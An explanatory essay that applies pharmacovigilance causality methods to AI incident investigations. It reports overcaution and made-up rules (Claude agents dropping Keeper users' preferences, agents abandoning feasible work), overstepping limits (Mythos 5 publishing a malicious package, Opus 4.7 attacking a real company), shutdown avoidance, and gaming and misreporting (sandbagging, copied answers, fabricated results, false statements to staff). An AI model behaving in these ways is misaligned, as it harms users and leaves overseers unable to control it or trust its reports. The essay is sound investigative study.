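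A doctor can withdraw the suspected cause. Investigators cannot do this with misalignment, which would be a disposition of the trained model, so Anthropic withdrew the innocent explanation instead. In the PyPI incident, this was Mythos 5's stated belief that the internet around it was a simulation. If that belief led the model to publish a malicious package, the model should stop once the belief is gone. If it continues, the belief was not necessary for the action. When a patient's reaction continues after a drug is withdrawn, the result is called a negative dechallenge and is evidence that the drug was not the cause. The same result in this test counts against the model because it weakens the innocent explanation.

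Anthropic came closest to withdrawing the disposition when it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these were impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. In simulated scenarios, this version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The result suggests that training can weaken the tendency, but it does not show what this version would have done in the incident.

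### The Mythos 5 experiments

One comparison removed the model's own history. Without it, separate instances of Mythos 5 read 79% of the tool outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's chain of thought showed that reading for about 1% of the outputs. It described 72% as part of a simulation, and for the other 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

However, this comparison changed two things at once. The separate instances had no history, and they were asked directly whether the evidence was real, which nobody had asked during the run. The history probably mattered too, because the model acknowledged real-world effects less often the later Anthropic paused the run to ask about them.

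Anthropic then tested the belief more directly by replaying five turns from each of two points: action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. In some replays the researchers added signs of a real system, such as realistic security certificates, to the output of the model's tools, and in others they added signs of a fake one.

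At action 67, the signs of a real system made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whichever signs it saw. At action 58, that rate was between 74% and 89% in every version. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

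The belief may still have made a difference, because the cues may not have removed it. A negative dechallenge likewise means little if the patient secretly kept taking the tablets. At the end of the replays, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with signs of a real system and in 10% of unedited ones, a gap small enough to be chance. Even when it acknowledged the possibility, it may not have taken it very seriously.

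The result was very different when Anthropic made a stronger edit, adding one line to a tool's output to state that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly the investigators' cues contradict the innocent explanation, which is that the model believed it was in a simulation. The last test alone could suggest that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, because it stopped when told the truth, while the tests with weaker cues could suggest that the simulation was an excuse. Together, the results fit a model that will attack a system it has good reason to think is real, but not one it has been plainly told is real. That is reckless, but it doesn't prove that the model knew the system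 was real. The model would stop on reading the added line whether it had sincerely believed in the simulation or had suspected the truth and taken advantage of the ambiguity.

The choice of edit also changes the incident's grade on the draft scale. Without the rerun question, Mythos 5's total was 2 or 4. The weaker cues would raise that to 3 or 5, and the explicit statement would lower it to 1 or 3, so the grade could be anything from "doubtful" to "probable". The rerun question should specify how clearly investigators must correct the misunderstanding. Ideally, they should test corrections of several strengths, as pharmacologists test several doses.

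Anthropic also tested whether the model kept going mainly because it had already started. It inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing in its context. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this pattern a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the Opus 4.7 incident and the one involving its internal research model.

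These results support both sides of the dispute. The original prompt set no limits on scope, so the 90% figure suggests a clearer instruction might have prevented the upload. But three turns later, the model carried on in most replays even though the instruction was still in the context, and that is harder to blame on whoever wrote the prompt.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, so the innocent explanation for its attack was that it believed it had permission. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system.

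In unedited replays, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. The rate fell only slightly, to 67%, when the researchers added a domain registration record showing that the business was years old. It fell to 23% when they added a banner to the system's output saying access was not permitted, and almost all of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer note in the user's turn prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

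This looks much more like an honest mistake about permission, because the attack mostly stopped when the supposed permission was removed. The contrast with Mythos 5 may be partly due to the edits, since the banner explicitly prohibited access, whereas the certificates only implied that a system was real. Opus 4.7 also made little effort to check, questioning ownership or authorisation in its chain of thought in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

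### The same method, automated

Designing such edits by hand is slow. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how much the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. One investigation costs about one or two dollars.

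In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code could return numbers above "max". When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points. The banner in the Opus 4.7 replays would fall just short of that threshold. For their evaluations, they filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift with trivial rewording, such as changing a character's name in a story. They rely on the measured results rather than CHIVE's written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

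They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the effect of an edit. An agent with such a tool did no better than one that had only read the transcript. One of the tools was the same kind that had suggested Mythos 5's environment was real while the model's chain of thought called it simulated. That tool's output almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

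In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues note that claims about a model's beliefs often assume the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Saying that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if it would have behaved differently without that thought. Anthropic's July explanation, that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation, also depended on the assumption that Claude would have behaved differently without that belief. However, most of the behaviours that CHIVE has explained are much simpler than a run of nearly 1,900 actions, so CHIVE may not work as well on incidents like this one.

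### What a replay can miss

Investigators can replay an incident only if someone saved enough of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious actions by AI models, lists a full transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. These may not be enough if the model used live websites or other outside services, which will have changed since. A language model can simulate those services, as in Anthropic's longer replays, but its responses may differ from what the real services would have sent, or may make the replay look like a test to the model under investigation.

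Replays also don't reproduce the original event exactly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. In the unedited replays from action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment less than half the time. So a single rerun in which a model behaves well shows very little, and many reruns can only show how likely the action was.

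Anthropic also replayed only parts of each run. Everything the model had done before the replay started stayed in its context, so some of the misbehaviour in the replays may be a continuation of earlier behaviour. Given the momentum effect, the influence of those earlier turns could be substantial. The semaglutide case had a similar weakness, because the man started the second trial with some of the drug still in his body.

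Language models also did most of the grading, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every grade by hand. The researchers are more confident in comparisons between edited and unedited replays than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sets of replays similarly.

Aditya and Gerson, who studied several open models, warn that it can also be unclear what an edit has changed. In one of their experiments, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding pitch for a company whose technology was being used to spy on an ethnic minority. It revealed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the company's files reduced the rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when the researchers also removed several other possible motives. When an action has several causes, removing one may change little. The weak effect of the realism cues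 on Mythos 5 therefore doesn't prove that the simulation belief played no part.

### Why a successful patch proves little

After an incident, a developer will usually fix whatever seems to have gone wrong, but the behaviour can stop even if the fix hasn't removed the cause. A painkiller can stop a headache whatever is causing it, and a filter that blocks destructive commands can stop both a confused model and a hostile one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that such a filter should be enough for a model that was merely confused, whereas a model that intends to subvert its developers will look for a way round it. That difference may not appear until much later.

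Clarifying a model's instructions gives better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. One of the essay's ten examples of worrying behaviour that turned out to have an innocent explanation involves models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems, even when instructed not to. They stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. Confusion about the instructions is the simplest explanation, but a model that preferred to avoid shutdown and was willing to obey a direct order would have behaved the same way.

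Developers also tend to change many things at once. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic added monitors, hardened its test environments, set new requirements for outside contractors and expanded its alignment training. If no similar incident follows, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. The same problem arises with the flupirtine patients who may have stopped all their painkillers together.

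A rechallenge would help, and researchers can do one in a sealed simulation by removing one fix at a time to see whether the behaviour comes back. They can also leave a fix in place and watch what the model does next. Anthropic tried this in a small number of replays with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions to get round the block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information.

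## Can a causal verdict be stated as a probability?

A doctor can't tell from a grade such as "possible" or "probable" how likely it is that the drug was to blame. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Reasoning About Individual Drug Causality in a Multifactorial World* (2026), the physician Eytan Ellenberg complains that such labels often give too little guidance for decisions such as whether to stop a treatment or try it again. In *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (1986), Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues showed how assessors can give a probability instead, if they are willing to put numbers on their judgements. Claudio Naranjo, who had published his point scale five years earlier, was a co-author.

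### The formula

The method works with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 is the same as odds of 4 (0.80 / 0.20). The assessor starts with the *prior odds* that the drug caused the event, using only general knowledge about the drug and the patient's illness. Each kind of evidence from the case then contributes a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the drug caused the event than if it did not. Multiplying everything together gives the *posterior odds*:

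posterior odds = prior odds × LR(history) × LR(timing) × LR(characteristics) × LR(dechallenge) × LR(rechallenge)

History covers the patient's earlier experience with the drug and anything that puts the patient at special risk. Timing covers when the event began relative to the doses. Characteristics include laboratory findings, drug levels in the blood and how long the event lasted before withdrawal. The last two ratios cover what happened when the patient stopped the drug and what happened when the patient took it again. Evidence that fits both explanations equally well has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

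The prior odds come from two rates, for patients with the same illness who do and don't take the drug:

prior odds = (rate of the event with the drug − rate without it) / rate without it

The numerator is the rate of events that the drug causes, and the denominator is the rate of events that would have happened anyway. The formula assumes that the two groups of patients are otherwise alike.

Lane and colleagues count a drug as the cause of an event if the event would not have happened as and when it did without the drug. The drug still counts as the cause if the patient's illness was also necessary.

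### A child with diarrhoea

The group tried the method on a 17-month-old boy who caught a cold in December and had an ear infection by the third day. His paediatrician prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin. Within 24 hours he had diarrhoea, which lasted the whole ten-day course and cleared up within two days after he stopped taking the drug.

In a Montreal study, about 10% of children on amoxicillin had diarrhoea within a week. The group estimated that 2% would have had it anyway, based on two figures. About 2.5% of children had diarrhoea in their first week on another antibiotic, trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole, though that drug may have caused some of the cases. Small children taking no medicine have roughly one bout a year, or 1.9% a week. The 2% estimate gives prior odds of (10 − 2) / 2, or 4, that amoxicillin caused a given case.

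| Evidence | Probability if amoxicillin was the cause | Probability if it was not | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | – | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| History: he attends day care, and it is winter | – | – | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Timing: it began within a day | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Characteristics: it lasted until he stopped the drug | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 5.53 | 0.85 |
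| Dechallenge: it ended within two days | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 8.85 | 0.90 |
| Rechallenge: none | – | – | 1.0 | 8.85 | 0.90 |

Day care and winter both raise the risk of diarrhoea from an infection, so they make the drug a less likely cause. The timing hardly matters, because diarrhoea from the boy's original infection would also have tended to start early, but it would still add two points on the Naranjo scale. The strongest evidence was how long the diarrhoea lasted, which the group had missed when they first judged the case informally. The group's one paediatrician supplied most of the probabilities.

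The prior mattered even more. If the boy had taken trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole and all the ratios had stayed the same, rates of 2.5% and 2% would have given prior odds of 0.25. The final probability would have been 0.36, so the same illness would probably not have been a drug reaction.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Each ratio has to take the earlier evidence as given. The paediatrician thought that diarrhoea from an infection had a 9% chance of ending on the tenth or eleventh day. But the boy's diarrhoea had already lasted at least nine days when he stopped the drug, and only 22% of cases caused by infection last that long. Of those, 41% (0.09 / 0.22) would end in the next two days, so 0.41 is the right figure for the table.

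An assessor who forgot this might calculate the probability, from the outset, that the diarrhoea would last until withdrawal and then end within two days. That probability is 46% if amoxicillin was the cause (0.70 × 0.66) and 9% if it was not, a ratio of about 5. This ratio already includes the 3.2 for persistence, so multiplying by 3.2 again would count persistence twice and raise the final probability from 0.90 to 0.97.

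Some facts don't need this care. Attending day care doesn't change how soon amoxicillin would cause diarrhoea, so the timing ratio can ignore it.

The mistake is easy to make with AI incidents, because much of the evidence comes from one transcript. For example, Mythos 5's early remark that the upload would be a real attack may reflect the same doubt as its later answers to Anthropic's questions about real systems. An assessor who has already counted the remark should give the answers a ratio much closer to 1.

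### Comparison with the Naranjo scale

A point scale limits how much any one fact can count. When the invented patient with liver injury tested positive for hepatitis E, her Naranjo score fell by only one point. A likelihood ratio has no such limit, so the same test result could cut the odds that the drug caused the injury by a factor of 20 or more.

Lanctot and Naranjo (1995), in *Comparison of the Bayesian-Approach and a Simple Algorithm for Assessment*, tested a standardised version of the Bayesian method against the Naranjo scale on 106 difficult cases. Because some patients had taken more than one suspect drug, there were 130 ratings. The two methods ranked the cases in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.45. The Naranjo scale scored 128 of the 130 between 1 and 8.9, in the "possible" and "probable" range, whereas the Bayesian method gave 83 a probability of at least 0.75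 and 30 a probability of 0.25 or less.

Lanctot and Naranjo concluded that the scale is useful for screening and that the Bayesian method is better at telling drug reactions from other events. The second conclusion needs more support than these figures provide, because more decisive answers are better only if they are right, and a comparison with a point scale can't show whether they are.

Lane and colleagues accept that there is usually no way to check the final probability. But researchers can check many of its components, such as how soon diarrhoea starts in children on amoxicillin. The group also admits that the method isn't yet repeatable, since assessors have to work out for themselves which probabilities to estimate.

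### Networks that predict an expert's verdict

A Bayesian network automates part of this work. It links variables, such as the timing of the event and the result of withdrawing the drug, with probabilities for how each depends on the others. *Probabilistic expert systems and graphical modelling* describes a network that estimates the chance that a suspect drug caused a reaction. The network's structure was based on background biology, and microbiologists supplied the probabilities.

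The regional drug-safety centre in Porto, Portugal, has used a different kind of network since 2018, as Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*. An expert designed the network, and its probabilities come from more than 12 years of reports that the centre's staff had already graded. The network provides preliminary grades when experts are busy or away.

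In one case, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. He recovered after stopping the drug and taking a steroid. The network assigned 83.15% to the grade "probable". That figure is the network's confidence that the centre's expert would choose that grade, not the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives.

The expert agreed with 71.4% of the network's "definite" verdicts and 87.3% of its "probable" ones. Algarvio and colleagues write that the network's errors were always conservative, one level below the expert's grade. That can't be true of the "definite" verdicts, because "definite" is the highest grade and the network's verdict must have been higher than the expert's whenever they disagreed.

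They also warn that the network may have copied the expert's biases. Nobody has updated it since 2018, so its training data don't include the surge of reports during the 2021 Covid vaccination campaign. A drug company's network in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Facilitate Individual Case Causality Assessment* used about 50,000 reports, but it too predicts causality assessments. A network trained on developers' verdicts about AI incidents would have the same weakness. If it had been trained on Anthropic's report of July 2026, it would have named the test harness as the cause.

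### Why the method stayed rare

*Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* (2016) notes that Bayesian methods are more credible than the alternatives but less accepted, because the calculations are complex. Lane and colleagues thought their method unsuitable for filing large numbers of reports quickly, which is mostly what safety centres do, and recommended it for cases where the answer really matters. The method also needs event rates with and without the drug, which may not exist for a new medicine or a rare event.

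### An AI incident with invented numbers

An assessor might suspect that misalignment, in the broad sense, caused Mythos 5's PyPI upload. Under the definition Lane's group uses, misalignment was a cause if the upload would not have happened without the model's biased reasoning or recklessness. The rival explanation is that a careful and fair-minded model would also have uploaded the package, because the test setup was so misleading. The assessor could assess the misconfiguration instead and get a high probability for that as well, since misalignment and the misconfiguration may both have been necessary.

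The evidence in the table is real, but all the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds for a sceptical assessor | Odds for an undecided assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 0.11 (1 to 9) | 1 (1 to 1) |
| The model often took severely harmful actions in a simulated exercise | 2 | 0.22 | 2 |
| It rarely acknowledged signs of a real system that separate instances recognised | 4 | 0.89 | 8 |
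| It did not upload the package by the original route when a tool's output stated that the host was live | 0.5 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Final probability | – | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The last ratio is below 1 because a careful model would have stopped after that statement, while a reckless one might have carried on.

These two assessors agree about every piece of evidence, yet one thinks misalignment probably wasn't the cause and the other thinks it probably was. For the sceptic to reach 0.80 without changing their prior, the three ratios would have to multiply to 36 instead of 4. So when the evidence is only moderately strong, much of the dispute is about the prior. New evidence can also change a verdict. Anthropic, for example, seems to have changed its mind between July and September because of the many experiments it ran in between.

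### Where a prior could come from

The most direct source for the prior odds would be the kind of rates Lane's group used. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. If the newer models stand in for a version of Mythos 5 without the misalignment, the prior odds are (80 − 30) / 30, or about 1.7, a probability of 0.63.

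This estimate is rough at best. The newer models may still have some of the same tendency, which would make it too low. The exercise also offered no solution within the permitted scope, so the rates could be very different in an ordinary test. An assessor who uses these rates for the prior has to drop the ratio of 2 from the table, because it comes from the same exercise.

Another possible source is the record of earlier alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, including the shutdown experiments and a study of models that blackmailed people. Some of the others are:

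- Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers inserted defamatory material about Anthropic. It had taken the material for an attack, and its training had taught it to ignore such attacks.
- DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test. It had often read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.
- Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit rule to use only one tool when that tool was corrupted. It stopped doing so once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.
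- Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by copying test answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

A transcript can look like deception or sabotage when the model has misread its situation, and some of the listed explanations would have been hard to guess without further experiments. An assessor who sees only the alarming action should therefore not treat it as strong evidence of intent.

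But the list doesn't give a base rate, because the cases were chosen to make this point, as the essay openly says. The essay claims that most such investigations in the literature have ended the same way, but it doesn't count those that found misalignment or reached no answer. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, finding no misalignment among them would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

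Whether an explanation counts as benign also depends on the definition of misalignment. The essay uses the narrow definition, which depends on what the system knew. One of its benign explanations is that Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because its drive to complete the user's goals outweighed the risks. Anthropic later called a very similar tendency recklessness and counted it as misalignment. So even a complete list of this kind would not provide a prior for misalignment in the broad sense, which the table uses.

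To produce a usable base rate, investigators would have to select incidents by a fixed rule before they know the explanation, examine them all the same way, and report the unresolved ones. No developer seems to have published such a rate.

### Is the precision false?

Critics of the method can fairly object that a figure such as 0.31 looks like a measurement when it came from guesses. Lane's group unintentionally illustrates this by recommending that an assessor who knows only that a rate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 use 1 in 2,558. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who saw only the result would assume that someone had measured the rate.

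One view is that a probability has a clear meaning even without data. It is the price at which the assessor would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. This definition works well for claims that will eventually be settled, such as whether a patient's symptoms will return within a day, but less well for claims about the cause of a past event, because people may never find out whether they are true.

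It is more practical to give ranges, as both Lane's group and Ellenberg recommend. If the prior odds in the amoxicillin case were half or twice as large, the final probability would be 0.82 or 0.95, and the drug would remain the likely cause. The result in the AI example varies much more, from 0.05 with all three ratios halved and the sceptical prior to 0.97 with all three doubled and even prior odds. That range is too wide to justify publishing a number from the middle of it as a finding.

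The calculation is still useful as a worksheet, because assessors who fill it in have to say where they disagree. They can also work backwards from a final probability to the prior it implies. Someone who accepts the three ratios but puts the final probability of misalignment at only 10% must have started from a prior of about 3%, and other assessors can ask why.

A likelihood ratio also helps with negative results. In one of the essay's experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking could choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, and it never used this to hide a shortcut. The essay warns that the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood it. Suppose a model that knew it was doing wrong would hide the shortcut in only 30% of such tests, and an innocent model never would. Finding no cover-up would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which is weak evidence of innocence.

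An experiment can sometimes help resolve a disagreement between assessors. One assessor might give the overlooked signs of a real system a ratio of 4, while another might give them 1 on the grounds that only the separate instances had been prompted to look for such signs. With the sceptical prior, the second assessor would reach 0.10 instead of 0.31. Anthropic could narrow that gap by showing the same evidence to fresh instances without prompting them, and counting how often they raise the possibility that the system is real.

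## What can many incident reports show that one cannot?

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send drug regulators reports of suspected reactions, a practice known as *spontaneous reporting*. If one report describes muscle damage after a patient took a new medicine, the timing may be a coincidence. If such reports keep arriving for that medicine and seldom for others, assessors have a *signal*, a pattern that suggests a possible new causal link and calls for investigation. With a large collection of reports about AI systems, investigators could compare models in the same way.

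### Comparing shares of reports

Regulators rarely know exactly how many people took a drug, so reports alone can't tell them how often a reaction occurs. They use *disproportionality analysis* instead, which asks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. The analyst sorts the reports into four groups:

| | Reaction of interest | All other reactions |
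|---|---|---|
| Suspect drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares, and the *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares the odds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Suppose an AI incident database holds 1,000 reports about model X, including 20 of alleged sabotage, and 10,000 reports about other models, including 50 of alleged sabotage. The PRR is (20 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000), or 4. The ROR is (20 / 980) / (50 / 9,950), or about 4.1. The two are close because sabotage reports are rare in both groups.

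In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis set out the PRR method and proposed treating a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Model X easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 30.

Small counts need more care. If analysts expect 0.05 reports of a rare reaction to a little-used drug and receive one, the observed count is 20 times the expected count. Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that nothing unusual is going on, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a measure called the information component (IC):

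IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The expected count is the number of reports about the drug, multiplied by the number of reports of the reaction, divided by all reports. Adding a half to the observed and expected counts pulls their ratio towards 1, so statisticians call it *shrinkage*. The single report's ratio shrinks from 20 to 2.7 (1.5 / 0.55). With 20 reports and one expected, the raw ratio would also be 20, but it would shrink only to 13.7. The centre also looks at the lower end of the IC's 95% range, which cannot be above zero when there is only one report.

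For model X the expected count is 6.4, and shrinkage lowers the ratio of observed to expected reports only from 3.1 to 3.0.

### What can distort the ratio

Suppose a viral post then accuses model X of sabotage, and 40 more users report sabotage although the model hasn't changed. X now has 60 sabotage reports among 1,040, and the PRR rises to about 11.5. Drug-safety specialists call this *stimulated reporting*, and the usual statistics don't detect it. The 95% confidence interval moves from 2.4 to 6.7 before the post to 8.0 to 16.7 after it, so the signal looks stronger. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a change in who reports. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because the counts are no longer small.

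Publicity about a different problem lowers the PRR instead. If such publicity had led 1,000 users to complain that X was slow, X's total number of reports would have doubled and the PRR for the original problem would have fallen from 4 to 2.

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of drug reactions were never reported to a regulator. Under-reporting would not affect the PRR if it were equal for every drug and reaction, but people are more likely to report a dramatic reaction or a reaction to a new drug. Similarly, a user may report that an AI deleted a database but not notice that it wrote subtly worse code.

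Duplicates inflate the count when a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer all report the same case. If ten of the 20 sabotage reports about X were duplicates, removing them would halve the PRR to about 2.

Even a clean PRR of 4 would not mean that X is four times as likely to sabotage a user's work. The 20 reports might come from 10,000 sessions or 10 million, and the database doesn't record how many sessions there were. X might also have unusually few reports about anything else, which would make sabotage a larger share of its total. A signal is therefore a hypothesis that has to be tested with other data.

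### One signal that held up and one that didn't

Bayer withdrew the cholesterol-lowering drug cerivastatin in 2001 after reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. US regulators had received at least 16 times as many reports of fatal cases per prescription for cerivastatin as for any similar drug. Graham and colleagues later confirmed the higher risk in the records of about 250,000 patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs. In their 2004 study, patients taking cerivastatin alone went to hospital with rhabdomyolysis at a rate of 5.34 per 10,000 person-years, about 12 times the rate of 0.44 for three similar drugs.

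The signal for varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, looked almost as bad. Moore and colleagues (2011) found that the odds of a US report describing suicidal behaviour or depression were 8.4 times as high for varenicline as for nicotine replacement. Regulators had already put their strongest warning on the drug. But people who give up smoking often become depressed even without medicine, and press coverage had linked varenicline to suicide.

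In 2016 a trial called EAGLES randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, another drug, nicotine patches or a placebo. Among those with no psychiatric history, 1.3% of the varenicline group had a significant psychiatric event, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a psychiatric history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The US regulator removed its strongest warning from varenicline that year. The trial was too small to rule out a slight increase in suicide, but its results did not support anything like the eightfold difference in reports.

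### What AI incident databases record

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit material, mostly news articles, and editors group articles about the same event under one number, which removes many duplicates. Entries name the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and the people harmed. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs a monitor that automatically finds news articles about incidents.

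Both databases depend heavily on journalists, so they miss most of what the press doesn't cover. Their entries often lack the exact model version, the model's instructions and the full transcript, which are needed to answer most of the questions on the draft scale for AI incidents. They don't record how many people used the system without trouble. They also lack a standard dictionary of terms like the one drug-safety databases use, so one user may report "sabotage" where another would report a "bug", which makes even the numerator of a PRR unreliable.

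Reporting schemes could fill some of these gaps. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed mandatory reports that include technical data about the system and the circumstances of the harm. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore has to judge whether the model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report under this category. The threshold is lower in drug safety, where a doctor needs only a suspicion to report and assessors later grade how likely it is that the drug caused the harm.

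### The sabotage claims of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, posted that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), nearly 3 million people saw the claim. Three days later the pixel artist Astropulse compared two image models trained on his work. The one he built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini Neon produced clean images after 4,000. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, then said that Neon had audited Keeper's code and found that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences.

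These look like stimulated reports. Astropulse wrote that he tested his own work after seeing other people's posts. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that when someone asked Kozloski how he had framed the audit, he said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That is a leading question, and most large codebases contain faults that an auditor could describe as sabotage. A fairer audit would give Neon code from several models, hide which model wrote each sample, and ask it to list the faults.

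Duplicates are also easy to see in a set of reports. Schirano's complaint appears in MadRobot, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) and in РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. A count of articles would include his complaint three times.

But a stimulated report can still be true. Publicity may have prompted Kozloski to investigate, but it can't explain what his engineer found in the logs, because Keeper's problems began in October, before the viral posts. By Kozloski's account, which Freedom Bunker reproduces, the head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents called ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelved it, and another soon did the same with skin tone. Claude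 told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included.

Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. The rule also discarded features the matching software didn't track, such as freckles, so an ideological motive can't explain everything it removed.

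If the logs are accurate, they are better evidence than any number of angry posts, because outsiders could check them against the code history. They show false statements to staff and a disregarded instruction. They don't show whether the agent that made each statement knew what the others had done. Neon wrote the summary of the timeline, so an independent reader should go through the original logs.

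### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". Deccan Chronicle reports that he accepted that Claude makes mistakes and that other agents might find them. He attributed some of the behaviour to overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too strictly. A Russian article, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, adds that Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in models without its latest training changes, including Claude Opus 5.5. Arbus asked users to send the IDs of affected sessions so that the company could investigate.

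Overcaution fits the Keeper case well, since a helper agent made up a rule and other agents treated it as settled. Overcaution also fits complaints about unfinished work. It is a poor explanation for Astropulse's claims that Claude slowed his training runs and built something different from what it had told him, which would have to be due to ordinary mistakes or something else.

The Russian article also gives figures from Anthropic's own tests, which have a denominator. When testers gave Claude Mythos 5.2 open-ended research tasks, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. So users who complained that Claude gave up on their research may have noticed a real change, though the figures can't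 show why it gave up.

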